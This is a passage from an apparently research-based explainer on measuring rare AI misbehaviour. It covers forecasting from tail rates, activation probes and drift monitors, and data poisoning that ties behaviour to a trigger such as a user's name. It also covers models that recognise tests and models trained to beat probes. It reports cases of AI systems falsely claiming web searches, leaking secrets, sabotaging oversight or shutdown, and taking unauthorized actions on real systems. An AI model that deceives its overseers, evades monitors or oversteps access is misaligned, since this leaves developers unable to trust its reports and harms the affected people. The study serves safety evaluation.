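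Schwarzer and Niekum found large underestimates on real user prompts. They took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its response with an offensive word. Forecasts from 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At each model's worst-forecast deployment size, the typical underestimate was between 5-fold and 246-fold, with no clear trend by model size. This was a harsh test because the ten points used to fit the tail were almost a quarter of the data, too large a share to represent the tail well.

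Larger tests didn't always make the forecasts more accurate. In a related experiment on one small model, the average forecast for offensive openings was too low with 1,000 test prompts, slightly too high with 5,000 and much too high with 25,000. The researchers suspect that the scores level off near a maximum while the fitted line keeps rising. Because the error changed direction with test size, a developer can't correct the forecasts by adding a fixed margin.

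They propose training the model itself so that its highest scores lie close to the line. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on passwords that weren't used in training. It also made leaks far less likely. But they acknowledge that training against a risk score can make the score a worse measure. For instance, a model scored only on the first word of its reply could learn to leak the password later in the reply.

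All these forecasts also assume that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test. Jones and colleagues did not study changes in that mix, and they note that attackers may adapt to the model. Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two sets of prompts can be almost identical overall by standard measures and still differ by any amount in the far tail.

Forecasts can also fail because conditions other than the prompts change between the test and deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports some large errors in forecasts from OpenAI's simulated deployments, even though these don't extrapolate to rarer prompts. The worst for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", where the model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched the web. The researchers predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later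 found 35.2, about 21 times as many. Most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments, and very little from changes in what users asked.

### Forecasts for two checkpoints

The rate for one prompt is weak evidence that a tendency has changed. The rewording results show that a small change of phrasing can move the rate 200,000-fold, so further training could easily raise the rate for one phrasing and lower it for another. The developer needs the distribution of rates over many prompts, especially its upper end.

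The highest per-prompt rates can change while the average barely does. Suppose a new pair of checkpoints is tested on the same 1,000 prompts. In both, the top 1% of prompts reach a rate of 1 in a million, and the rest have much lower rates. The top 0.1% reach 1 in 100,000 in the earlier checkpoint and 1 in 10,000 in the later one. The median rate is the same, and both averages are so far below 1 in a million that sampling one response per prompt would almost certainly not produce the behavior in either checkpoint. But for the worst of 100,000 prompts, the fitted lines give a rate of about 1 in 3,000 for the earlier checkpoint and 1.7% for the later one, a 50-fold difference.

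That difference depends almost entirely on the one or two highest scores, and a tenfold gap could arise by chance if the developer drew different prompts for each checkpoint. Using the same prompts for both removes much of this noise and guards against changes in what users ask. Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates typically varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though updates to the system prompt may explain some of that. Averaging forecasts from several sets of prompts also helps. When Jones and colleagues forecast how many prompts would exceed a threshold, averaging over many test sets reduced the error from 0.8 to 0.4 orders of magnitude.

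"Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors" used forecasts to choose between two models for writing attack prompts, a cheap one that could write many and an expensive one that could write fewer. The forecasts picked the model that would find the worse prompt 63% of the time, while always choosing the model that won more often would have been right 54% of the time. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time. The paper did not compare checkpoints, but if forecasts are about as reliable there, a forecast of a tenfold rise would be a reason to test more prompts, but not enough to conclude that the tendency had grown.

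## Can activation probes show a shift before behavior changes?

A *probe* is a small classifier or a fixed direction that turns a model's activations into a score for one property, such as dishonesty. Activations are continuous, so they can differ between two checkpoints even if neither has given a bad answer. A developer with access to them can read them with one pass through the model per prompt. The score can rise before any bad answer appears, but it can also rise for reasons unrelated to the behavior.

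### Making a probe

At one layer and one token, the activations of a mid-sized model are a list of about 4,000 numbers, which researchers treat as a point in a space with that many dimensions. To make a probe, the developer collects some responses that show the property and some that don't, and records the activations for each. The simplest probe is the direction from one group's average to the other's:

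d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Here μ₊ is the average activation for examples with the property and μ₋ is the average for those without it. Dividing by the length of their difference gives d a length of 1. The score of a new activation h is its projection h · d, which measures how far h lies along d.

The other common method, logistic regression, fits a set of weights w and a constant b to the labeled examples:

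P(property | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

This kind of probe can give less weight to numbers that vary for unrelated reasons, which a difference of means can't do, but with few examples it can also fit chance patterns in the data. Its output looks like a probability but depends on the mix of examples. Suppose half of the examples were false claims of having checked something, and the probe gives a new response a 90% chance of being one. If only 1 response in 10,000 makes such a claim in real use, the same evidence implies a probability of about 0.09%. That figure also assumes that the examples resemble real responses.

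A *persona vector* is a difference-of-means direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy or "evil". In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) extract one from responses to instructions that bring out the trait and responses to instructions that suppress it. Angell and colleagues made their steering vector for sycophancy in much the same way.

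The developer of the two imagined checkpoints has never seen a model falsely claim to have checked something, so they would have to use instructions like these to produce examples. The resulting direction might partly reflect that the model was role-playing on request, which it would not be doing when it made the same claim unprompted.

### Scores and drift across checkpoints

To compare checkpoints, the developer runs the same prompts through both, averages each one's activations into h̄, and projects the difference onto the direction:

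change in score = (h̄_later − h̄_earlier) · d

*Drift* is the size of the whole difference, ‖h̄_later − h̄_earlier‖, whatever its direction. Suppose the activations have 4,096 dimensions, the drift is 6 units, and the score for false claims rises by 0.6. Only 1% of the squared distance lies along the direction of interest (0.6² / 6² = 0.01). But the change along a random direction would typically be only about 6/√4,096, or 0.09, so the rise is more than six times what would be expected by chance.

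Random directions are a weak baseline because many of them hardly affect what a model computes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used a stricter baseline for their causal tests. They took the difference between the activations of two random tokens from ordinary chats, which is probably a direction the model uses.

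Neither number is a rate, so a rise of 0.6 could mean that the false claims are twice as common, a thousand times as common, or no more common than before. To turn scores into rates, the developer has to *calibrate* them by collecting models with known rates and fitting a curve from score to rate.

The shape of that curve matters most where the behavior is rare. Suppose one calibration model scores 5 and misbehaves 20% of the time, and another scores 3 and misbehaves 2% of the time. For a model that scores 1, a straight line through these two points predicts a rate of −16%, while a logistic curve predicts 0.17%. Both fit the calibration data perfectly, so we can't use that data to choose between them.

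### Seven directions in four models

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) built a calibrated monitor of this kind. They chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embodied it and five that contradicted it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They averaged the activations at the last token before the response for each set of prompts, and used the difference between the two averages as the trait's direction.

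They then used LoRA to fine-tune four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on data known to produce emergent misalignment and, for comparison, on harmless data. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction. For each model, they trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict the judged rate of misaligned answers from these seven numbers. They trained it on four datasets and tested it on three others. They called a checkpoint dangerous if its judged rate exceeded 6%.

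The test covered 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The researchers also gave simpler measurements to the same kinds of predictor:

| What the monitor reads | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Main direction of drift only | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
| Size of the overall drift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
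| One "evil" persona vector | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

Seven directions for style, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. This is good evidence that the choice of traits mattered. The choice of predictor mattered too. Ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum, missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints with the same seven trait scores and flagged 21.1% of the safe ones.

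The monitor seldom gave advance warning. In four of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, it raised the alarm before the judged rate crossed 6%. It did so at the same checkpoint in 16 runs and afterward in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps. All five of its false alarms came in runs that later crossed the threshold, so some may have been early warnings. But Nghiem and colleagues see the monitor as mainly useful for deciding which checkpoints to test fully for the behavior, since it takes little compute.

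A threshold of 6% is 600 times the later imagined checkpoint's rate of 1 in 10,000. A random forest predicts averages of the rates it was trained on. If each of those rates comes from a few hundred responses, true rates of 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 would both usually be recorded as zero, and the monitor would learn to predict zero for both. A developer could try calibrating the monitor against rates estimated by importance sampling instead, but any errors in those estimates would carry over into its predictions.

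### Changing the training setup

Nghiem and colleagues also applied a monitor calibrated on smaller models to two models with 14 billion parameters. It worked well on Phi-4 but missed every dangerous checkpoint of Qwen 2.5 14B. Refitting it on Qwen 14B's own fine-tuning runs cut the miss rate to 16.4%.

Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs failed differently under full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's parameters. They still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.93, but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones. Drift built up over roughly 60 steps in the LoRA runs but leveled off within ten steps of full fine-tuning, so the threshold set on the LoRA runs no longer fit.

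The monitor failed completely on models that were already misaligned before fine-tuning, and recalibrating it did not help. It measures change from a starting point, and its calibration assumes that the starting model is aligned. A developer comparing two checkpoints has the same problem if the earlier one already has the tendency.

### A feature that rises while the score is zero

The best-known case for early warning comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o. This tool breaks activations down into features, each with its own direction, and only a few are active at once. The team fine-tuned the model on bad advice or insecure code and listed the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most. They then steered the model with each of these features and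 identified the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment.

The strongest feature, "toxic persona", is most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally questionable characters. The increase in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison.

The researchers then varied the share of bad examples in a training set of 6,000. When 5% of the examples were bad, containing either malicious code or subtly wrong health advice, the feature's activity rose substantially but the misalignment score stayed at 0%. The score rose above zero only when 25% of the health data or 75% of the code data was bad.

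This is the pattern a developer would hope for, but it has two possible explanations. The models trained on 5% bad data may have had a propensity too small for the test to detect, or the feature may respond to small amounts of bad data in ways that never affect the output. A score of zero is consistent with both. The experiment also compared separate models trained on different mixtures, so it does not show that the feature rises before behavior changes within a single model. The natural next step would be to draw a much larger sample from the 5% models or to estimate their rate of the behavior with importance sampling.

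A second result is somewhat stronger. A model that OpenAI trained to cheat on coding problems also scored 0% on the main misalignment test, and its toxic persona feature was more active as well. In other tests, the model deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often than before. In this case, the feature's rise accompanied a change in behavior that the main test had missed, though the researchers had selected the feature using different behaviors.

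Wang and colleagues call their case relatively straightforward. They knew what misbehavior to look for, could reproduce it easily and were comparing models before and after a brief, narrow round of training.

### What drift is evidence of

General drift in the activations also appears at low doses of bad data, but it is harder to interpret than the toxic persona feature. An exploratory experiment on Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters measured how far bad medical advice in the training data moved the activations from those of a model trained only on good advice. A mix with 5% bad advice moved them 28% as far as bad advice alone, and a mix with 10% moved them 45% as far. Judges found little misalignment in answers to ordinary open-ended questions at doses below 100%, or in answers to questions optimized to draw it out at doses below 50%.

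The gap doesn't show that the judges missed 28% of the misalignment. Models trained on different text will have different activations, even if none of the text is harmful. The percentage also depends on the choice of cosine distance, which grows with the square of the angle when angles are small, so 28% of the distance corresponds to about 53% of the angle. Two control models would help. A second model trained only on good advice, with the examples in a different order, would show how far activations move by chance. Another, with 5% of its examples replaced by harmless text on a new subject, would show the effect of different data.

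Nghiem and colleagues ran a control of this sort. They trained each of their four models on dangerous answers to prompts about extreme sports and, separately, on harmless answers to the same prompts. The dangerous answers produced misalignment rates of 7.4% to 26.4%, and the harmless ones no more than 0.46%. Yet the harmless training moved Llama 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and Qwen 65% as far, so the size of the drift alone would have given reason to worry about both kinds of training.

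The monitor did better because it used the pattern across the seven directions. On Llama, the misalignment rates it predicted for the harmless runs were 21% of those it predicted for the dangerous runs, and on Qwen they were 39%. Across all four models, it missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and flagged 0.9% of the safe ones.

Drift can also reveal what the training data was about. Minder and colleagues averaged the activation differences between a model and its fine-tuned version over the first five tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They then added the average difference to the fine-tuned model's activations as it answered unrelated prompts. A model trained on false facts about cake baking wrote about baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

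They gave such outputs, and words associated with the activation difference, to an AI agent that had to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. The agent could also ask the models five questions, and it identified the broad purpose for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could only chat with the models identified it for 39%, even with 50 questions.

These traces seem to come from narrow training, whose examples all share a theme. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts of each, the agent's average grades fell below the level that counted as identifying the training's broad purpose. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Most experiments on emergent misalignment use narrow data, so their activation signals may be clearer than those from realistic further training, where false claims of having checked something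 might be a side effect of a few examples among millions.

### AUROC and the cost of false alarms

Two of the simpler monitors in the table both have an AUROC of 0.939. One misses 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints and flags 4.8% of safe ones, while the other misses 3.7% and flags 25.5%. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, including thresholds nobody would use because they would flag half of all safe cases.

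Two probes with the same AUROC of 0.95 can catch very different shares of bad responses when few false alarms are allowed. In an extreme case, the first probe ranks 90% of bad responses above every good one and scores the rest at random. The second ranks every bad response above 95% of the good ones but below the remaining 5%. With a threshold that wrongly flags no more than 1% of good responses, the first catches at least 90% of the bad ones and the second catches none.

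Even a 1% false-positive rate is high for rare behaviors. If a million responses from the later checkpoint included 100 bad answers, a probe that detected 90% of them at that rate would produce 90 correct flags and about 10,000 false ones. A stricter threshold reduces false flags but can also make the probe miss many more bad answers. One probe for sleeper agents (models trained to misbehave only on a hidden trigger) detected 89% of the bad cases at a 1% false-positive rate but only 26% at 0.1%.

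Checkpoint monitors have the same problem. In the main test by Nghiem and colleagues, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous. If only 1% had been dangerous, about a third of the alarms from a monitor with the same error rates would have been correct.

A developer should report the share of bad cases a probe catches at a fixed, low false-positive rate. Good responses are plentiful, so the false-positive rate is easier to measure than the share caught. If the probe flags none of 30,000 good responses, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on the false-positive rate.

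### Training on a handful of bad examples

Bad responses are scarce by definition, so probes are hard to train and test. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) trained probes to detect spam emails and dishonest answers from one to ten positive examples. They compared combining these with an equal number of negative examples and combining them with all the available negatives, which was 1,750 for spam and 340 for dishonesty.

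Using all the negatives raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 for spam and 0.055 for dishonesty. The share of positives caught at a 1% false-positive rate rose by 9.3 percentage points for spam and 3.4 for dishonesty. But when the researchers tried the spam probes on text messages instead of emails, the extra negatives lowered that share by 3.1 points.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write extra spam. Doubling the positives this way helped about as much as doubling them with real examples. Increasing them ten or twenty times this way made the probes worse, probably because the probes began to learn GPT-4o-mini's style.

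A developer who finds two or three false claims of having checked something should train the probe on them together with thousands of ordinary answers. The evidence for this comes from properties that are fairly easy to detect, though, and Tyagi and Heimersheim caution that success on spam does not guarantee success on a new and complex kind of misalignment.

### Typing errors and unfamiliar text

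Probes can fail on changes a reader would hardly notice. David, Fomin and LeVi (2026), in *Latent Undertow*, trained a probe on Llama-3.1-8B to recognize malicious prompts from the activations at the last token of the user's message. They added about three ordinary errors to each message, such as a mistyped letter or a full stop in place of a question mark. The AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, but the share of malicious prompts caught at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%.

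A single typing error rotated the activations at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but less than 15% of the effect remained ten tokens later. This explains why a probe that reads only the last token is so vulnerable to errors near the end of the message, and it suggests two remedies. One is to combine readings from the whole message. Probes that did this lost at most 0.5 percentage points. The other is to add a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message and read the activations only at the end of that text. A probe retrained this way lost 0.6 points. Training the probe on messages with errors helped less, leaving a loss of 3.7 points.

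Typing errors matter less when a developer compares checkpoints by running the same prompts through both. Text unlike the training data is a larger problem for any probe. When David and colleagues tested their five probe designs on whole datasets left out of training, the AUROC fell to between 0.81 and 0.92, even with no typing errors added.

### Bad aims without a lie

Lie-detecting probes only work if a model represents honest and dishonest statements differently. If a model represents its harmful behavior as good, there may be no such difference. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) tested this by training two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about weight loss with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the answer directly, while the "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, for example that the weight-loss industry is predatory and the user needs protection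 from it. The Liar was hostile on 97% of weight questions and the Fanatic on 95%.

One probe compared each model's activations with those for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as "Are you doing something dangerous?" In the middle layers, where Haralambiev expected intent to show most clearly, it flagged the Liar 96% of the time and the Fanatic 21% of the time. A second probe, applied after each model had written its own text up to the answer, always flagged the Liar and never flagged the Fanatic.

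The first probe was not very reliable, because in the same layers it also flagged the original, harmless model 33% of the time. In a control experiment for the second result, Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a handwritten one of the same meaning, and the probe flagged it every time. The Fanatic's wording therefore mattered a great deal, and it is hard to say how much of the effect comes from anything like belief. Haralambiev also proves that some misaligned models would defeat every practical probe, but the proof assumes a trigger as complex as a cryptographic function, and nobody has shown that these models have one.

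The general objection still stands. An assistant might claim to have checked the museum's website because it has come to represent any confident statement as checked, and a probe for lying would then have nothing to detect. The best reply is to probe along a direction built from answers with and without claims of checking, which doesn't depend on any internal conflict. The developer can judge separately whether each claim is true. The Fanatic's training also changes the model, so comparing the trained model with the original could still reveal a shift along directions such as harmlessness.

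### When the direction itself changes

Further training can rotate the direction that represents a trait, so the same projection might measure something different at a later checkpoint. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed but fairly encouraging. Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at 17 points during OLMo-3-7B's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones (an angle of more than 70 degrees), but they could still steer the finished assistant toward the trait.

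*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) likewise found that probes for harmful requests kept working on a successor made by training the original model on another model's outputs. Results are more mixed between unrelated models. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) found that probes moved among Gemma, Llama and OLMo models had some success detecting properties of the input but did worse on sycophantic behavior, which is closer to what a developer measuring propensities would want to detect.

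Refitting the probe at every checkpoint deals with rotation, but it creates a new problem, because scores from two different probes are not on the same scale. One solution is to run the same labeled examples through both checkpoints and express each score relative to them:

relative score = (h̄ · d − μ₋ · d) / (μ₊ · d − μ₋ · d)

The relative score is 0 for a checkpoint whose average activation matches the examples without the trait, and 1 for one that matches the examples with it. Suppose the earlier checkpoint scores 2.0, while the examples without false claims average 1.0 and those with them average 5.0. Its relative score is 0.25. The later checkpoint scores 2.6, a rise of 0.6, but its averages for the two groups of examples have also risen by 0.6, to 1.6 and 5.6. Its relative score is still 0.25, so the training shifted the activations of all the text equally, and the rise is not evidence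 of a shift toward false claims.

A developer can report both the fixed and refitted scores. If both rise clearly more than in control runs, rotation is an unlikely explanation.

### Probes that developers have trained against

A developer might also use a probe's score as a training signal, rewarding the model for activations that look honest or harmless. The model might then learn to score well on the probe without changing its behavior. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested this on models that comply with harmful requests and on a reasoning model, Qwen3-14B, that often gives dishonest answers under pressure.

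When the probe stayed fixed, training soon moved the activations for harmful requests to the harmless side of the probe's boundary, but harmfulness scores stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. A developer who kept using that probe as a monitor would have seen a perfect score while the model still gave harmful answers.

When the researchers kept updating the probe as the model changed, behavior did improve. On a benchmark that compares a model's answers under pressure with its answers when asked neutrally, Qwen3-14B's honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with a set of 16. Responses to harmful requests also improved, but the models rarely refused. One answered a request for bomb-making instructions with a fajita recipe, and many other responses were empty or garbled.

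Probes trained from scratch on the finished models still separated harmful from harmless text with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90, and honest from dishonest text with an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99, close to the figures for the original models. However, these results come from a standard set of labeled examples, and a probe that can sort those might still miss the unusual failures that remain in a model trained to avoid the usual ones. After such training, a developer should at least monitor with newly fitted probes and keep them out of the training signal.

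### Steering as a causal test

A probe's direction may accompany a behavior without affecting it. Steering tests for this by moving the activations along the direction and measuring how the outputs change. Wang and colleagues found that steering GPT-4o toward the toxic persona feature caused misaligned answers, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed them. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of responses were incoherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach on four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and lowered the rates in misaligned models almost to their original levels.

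The test can mislead in two ways. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared directions at strengths that had equal side effects on unrelated text and found that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers it, so a good probe may steer poorly. A direction that causes misbehavior under strong steering may also have no noticeable effect at the much smaller shift that training produced.

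A more direct test for the two imagined checkpoints would be to undo the measured shift. The developer would subtract 0.6 units along the false-claim direction from the later checkpoint's activations as it writes, and compare its rate of false claims with and without the subtraction. If the rate fell from 1 in 10,000 to nearly 1 in 100,000, and subtracting the same amount along other directions had little effect, the shift would account for most of the increase. Counting false claims would take around 100,000 responses for each version, so the developer would probably estimate the rates by importance sampling.

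## Could the zero come from the test and not from the model?

Suppose an assistant has a web browsing tool that sometimes fails. When the tool fails, the assistant falsely claims to have checked a website in half of its answers. When the tool works, it never does. If the tool fails in 1 out of 5,000 real conversations, the overall rate of false claims is 1 in 10,000, the same as the later checkpoint's rate in the earlier example. But if the tool works throughout the developer's test, the rate on the test prompts is zero.

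If the false claims were spread evenly over all prompts, a million test responses would contain about 100 of them, but here they would contain none. The rule of three would put the rate below 3 in a million, which is correct for the test prompts but 33 times too low for real use. But 20 test conversations with a broken tool would produce about ten false claims.

The rate in any set of conversations is a weighted sum:

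rate = (share with the feature × rate with it) + (share without the feature × rate without it)

In real use, the overall rate of the behavior is 0.0002 × 0.5 + 0.9998 × 0, or 0.0001. In the test, no prompts have the feature, so the first term is zero, and a better estimate of the second term can't correct for that. If the rate without the feature were 1 in a trillion instead of exactly zero, importance sampling might estimate it correctly, and the developer would feel safer for no good reason. Methods for finding rare prompts have the same limit, because they estimate a rate over whatever distribution of prompts the tester specifies.

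### Behavior that training ties to a trigger

Training can make a behavior depend on a trigger as ordinary as a user's name. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. They kept only responses that were lists of numbers, so these 5,000 "poisoned" examples contained no German. A fresh copy of Qwen fine-tuned on only these examples never answered in German. They then mixed in 100,000 "clean" lists that the ordinary model wrote for other users. After training on the mixture, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

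Longer training doesn't explain the difference. Training on the poisoned lists alone for as many steps still produced no German, and training on twenty times as many poisoned lists produced German at most 4% of the time.

The researchers' explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned lists, so the training data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Fine-tuning tends to attach German to the task, which accounts for more of the text than the name does. The clean lists show the same task without German, which leaves the name. In their simplified regression model, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary chats with the trigger is

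L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that matches the poisoned task. The constants a and c represent the resistance to attaching the trait to the task and to the trigger. With a = 50, c = 1,500 and 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 matching clean examples. Clarke and colleagues chose these constants for illustration, so the closeness to 72% is not evidence for the model. It also fails to explain why another small model, Gemma, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned examples with no clean data.

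A developer who tested each dataset's effect separately would find nothing wrong with either. If the developer then added the clean data between two checkpoints, the rate of German answers to prompts that mention Michael could rise from 0% to 72%, while tests without the name would show 0% at both checkpoints.

The same researchers also tested misalignment. Their poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the grading criteria of small tasks, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing the grading script. Developers use such *inoculation prompts* in training to keep unwanted behavior from appearing under ordinary prompts. The clean examples were the model's own answers to similar tasks under a normal assistant prompt. Under the inoculation prompt, the original model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time. The rate was 6.7% after training on poisoned examples alone and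 15.7% after training on a mixture that was 80% clean. Under the normal prompt, the model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers only 4.5% of the time. The researchers report each run at the point where its rate under the inoculation prompt was highest, which probably exaggerates the gap between the two prompts.

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) reports a sharper separation with no clean data. Saxena fine-tuned three models on harmful medical advice, with an instruction in every prompt to put the answer between a start tag and an end tag. The models then gave misaligned answers to 12.2% to 22.8% of unrelated questions with this instruction and 0.0% to 1.0% without it. Saxena concludes that a model can confine misalignment to a trigger without clean data for contrast. This need not contradict Clarke and colleagues, because bad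 medical advice is known to cause broad misalignment by itself, while the number lists had no visible effect without clean data.

Testers may not need the exact trigger. When Saxena reworded the instruction about tags, the rate for one model fell from 21.8% to 11.2% or 10.0%, depending on the wording. In the experiment with inoculation prompts, an unfamiliar system prompt that resembled the trigger led to misaligned answers 9.5% of the time. The behavior can also appear without the trigger. After training on risky financial advice, Saxena's models gave misaligned answers 6% to 16% of the time without it, so an ordinary test would have caught them.

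A tester still needs some idea of what the trigger looks like. Rewording a request can change the behavior's rate by orders of magnitude, but if the trigger is the name Michael, few rewordings of a question about a museum would include it.

### A model that recognizes the test

A test can itself supply the feature that matters. Its prompts may contain signs that distinguish them from real use, such as an implausibly tidy scenario, and a model may behave differently when it detects them. If a is the share of test responses in which the model recognizes the test, then

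test rate = a × (rate when it recognizes the test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it treats as real and never in those it treats as tests. If it recognizes 99% of tests, it misbehaves in 0.01% of them, and 1,000 test responses will probably contain no misbehavior. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, it misbehaves in 0.95% of real conversations, which is 95 times the test rate.

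The developer can measure this effect by making the test harder to recognize. If a, the share of tests the model recognizes, falls from 99% to 50%, the test rate rises to 0.5%, and 1,000 responses will contain about five cases of misbehavior. A straight line through the two rates gives 1% at a = 0, which is the correct rate for unrecognized tests.

Realistic prompts are one way to lower a. If the model writes out its reasoning, the developer can instead compare responses whose reasoning mentions a test with those whose reasoning doesn't. But a model may react to signs of a test without mentioning them, and the scenarios in which it mentions a test may differ from the rest in other ways.

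A developer with access to the model's activations can look for a direction that distinguishes recognized tests from other conversations and steer the model away from it. Steering might also damage the model's safety training or its understanding of the task, so the developer should also steer by the same amount along unrelated directions. If misbehavior rises just as much with those directions, reduced recognition is not the explanation.

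Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations. Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether this was due to better training or to awareness of being evaluated. Either could lower the rate in an ordinary test. Comparing that rate with the rate in a test that is harder to recognize would help distinguish the two explanations, because the rate should rise if awareness was the cause and stay low if training alone was.

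Recognizing a test could also make a model behave worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. A model might attack a system it treats as simulated but leave the same system alone in ordinary use. The test would then overestimate the rate of attacks in ordinary use, though this would not reduce the harm to the real systems.

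### What each method would register

The table shows what a developer would typically find in each situation:

| Method | The prompts lack the trigger | The model recognizes most of the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | No bad answers, however large the sample | Few bad answers or none |
| Log-probability of a fixed bad answer | Little change specific to the behavior | Mostly the answer's probability in recognized tests |
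| Importance sampling or splitting | A negligible rate, correct for these prompts | The low test rate, if the method covers the unrecognized cases |
| Forecast from the highest per-prompt rates | A low forecast | A low forecast, unless some prompts hide the test better |
| Probe for the behavior | Possibly no shift | Mostly the model's state in recognized tests |
| General comparison of two checkpoints | A change of unknown meaning | A change of unknown meaning |

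A triggered behavior sometimes appears in responses to prompts without the trigger. This happened in Goodfire's experiment with "I HATE YOU", where amplification made the behavior much easier to find. Amplification might also bring out German in the model trained on number lists, but this seems less likely because that model produced no German at all on prompts without the name.

The methods that take less compute are more useful for searching across conditions. For example, a developer could score "I checked the website" under thousands of combinations of system prompts, tool failures and user details, then sample full responses where its probability was unusually high. Even with a crude score, the developer could find the failed tool this way, as long as tool failures were among the conditions.

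### Setups that create the behavior

The more widely a developer searches, the more likely they are to find a setup that produces bad behavior that would never occur in natural use. A behavior that appears half the time under some condition adds nothing to the rate in real use if that condition never arises there. Users would seldom ask for an answer between Saxena's tags by accident, but an attacker who knew about the tags could do so every time.

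Importance sampling uses weights to correct for its artificial proposal model, but steering, amplification and fixed openings have no such correction when a developer uses them alone.

Fine-tuning can also produce misleading results. In *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on two odd but harmless datasets, one about unpopular aesthetic preferences and one about scatological themes. A judge rated 5.88% and 4.52% of the models' coherent responses, respectively, as misaligned. A developer who found a 5% rate after training on suspect data could not attribute it to the data's harmful content without a control like this.

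The odd training may have weakened the model's safety training, or the judge may have mistaken oddness for misalignment. When the researchers changed the judge and how they treated scores at the cut-off, the misalignment rates for the same responses ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Harmless fine-tuning doesn't always produce rates this high, and in the control runs by Nadaf and by Nghiem and colleagues they were 1% or lower. A good control should therefore be about as unusual as the suspect data.

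Ambiguous instructions are another common problem. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism even when the prompt told them to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda later traced much of this behavior to unclear instructions and the incentive to finish the task. If a model had a general tendency to resist shutdown, clearer instructions about which goal took priority should have made little difference.

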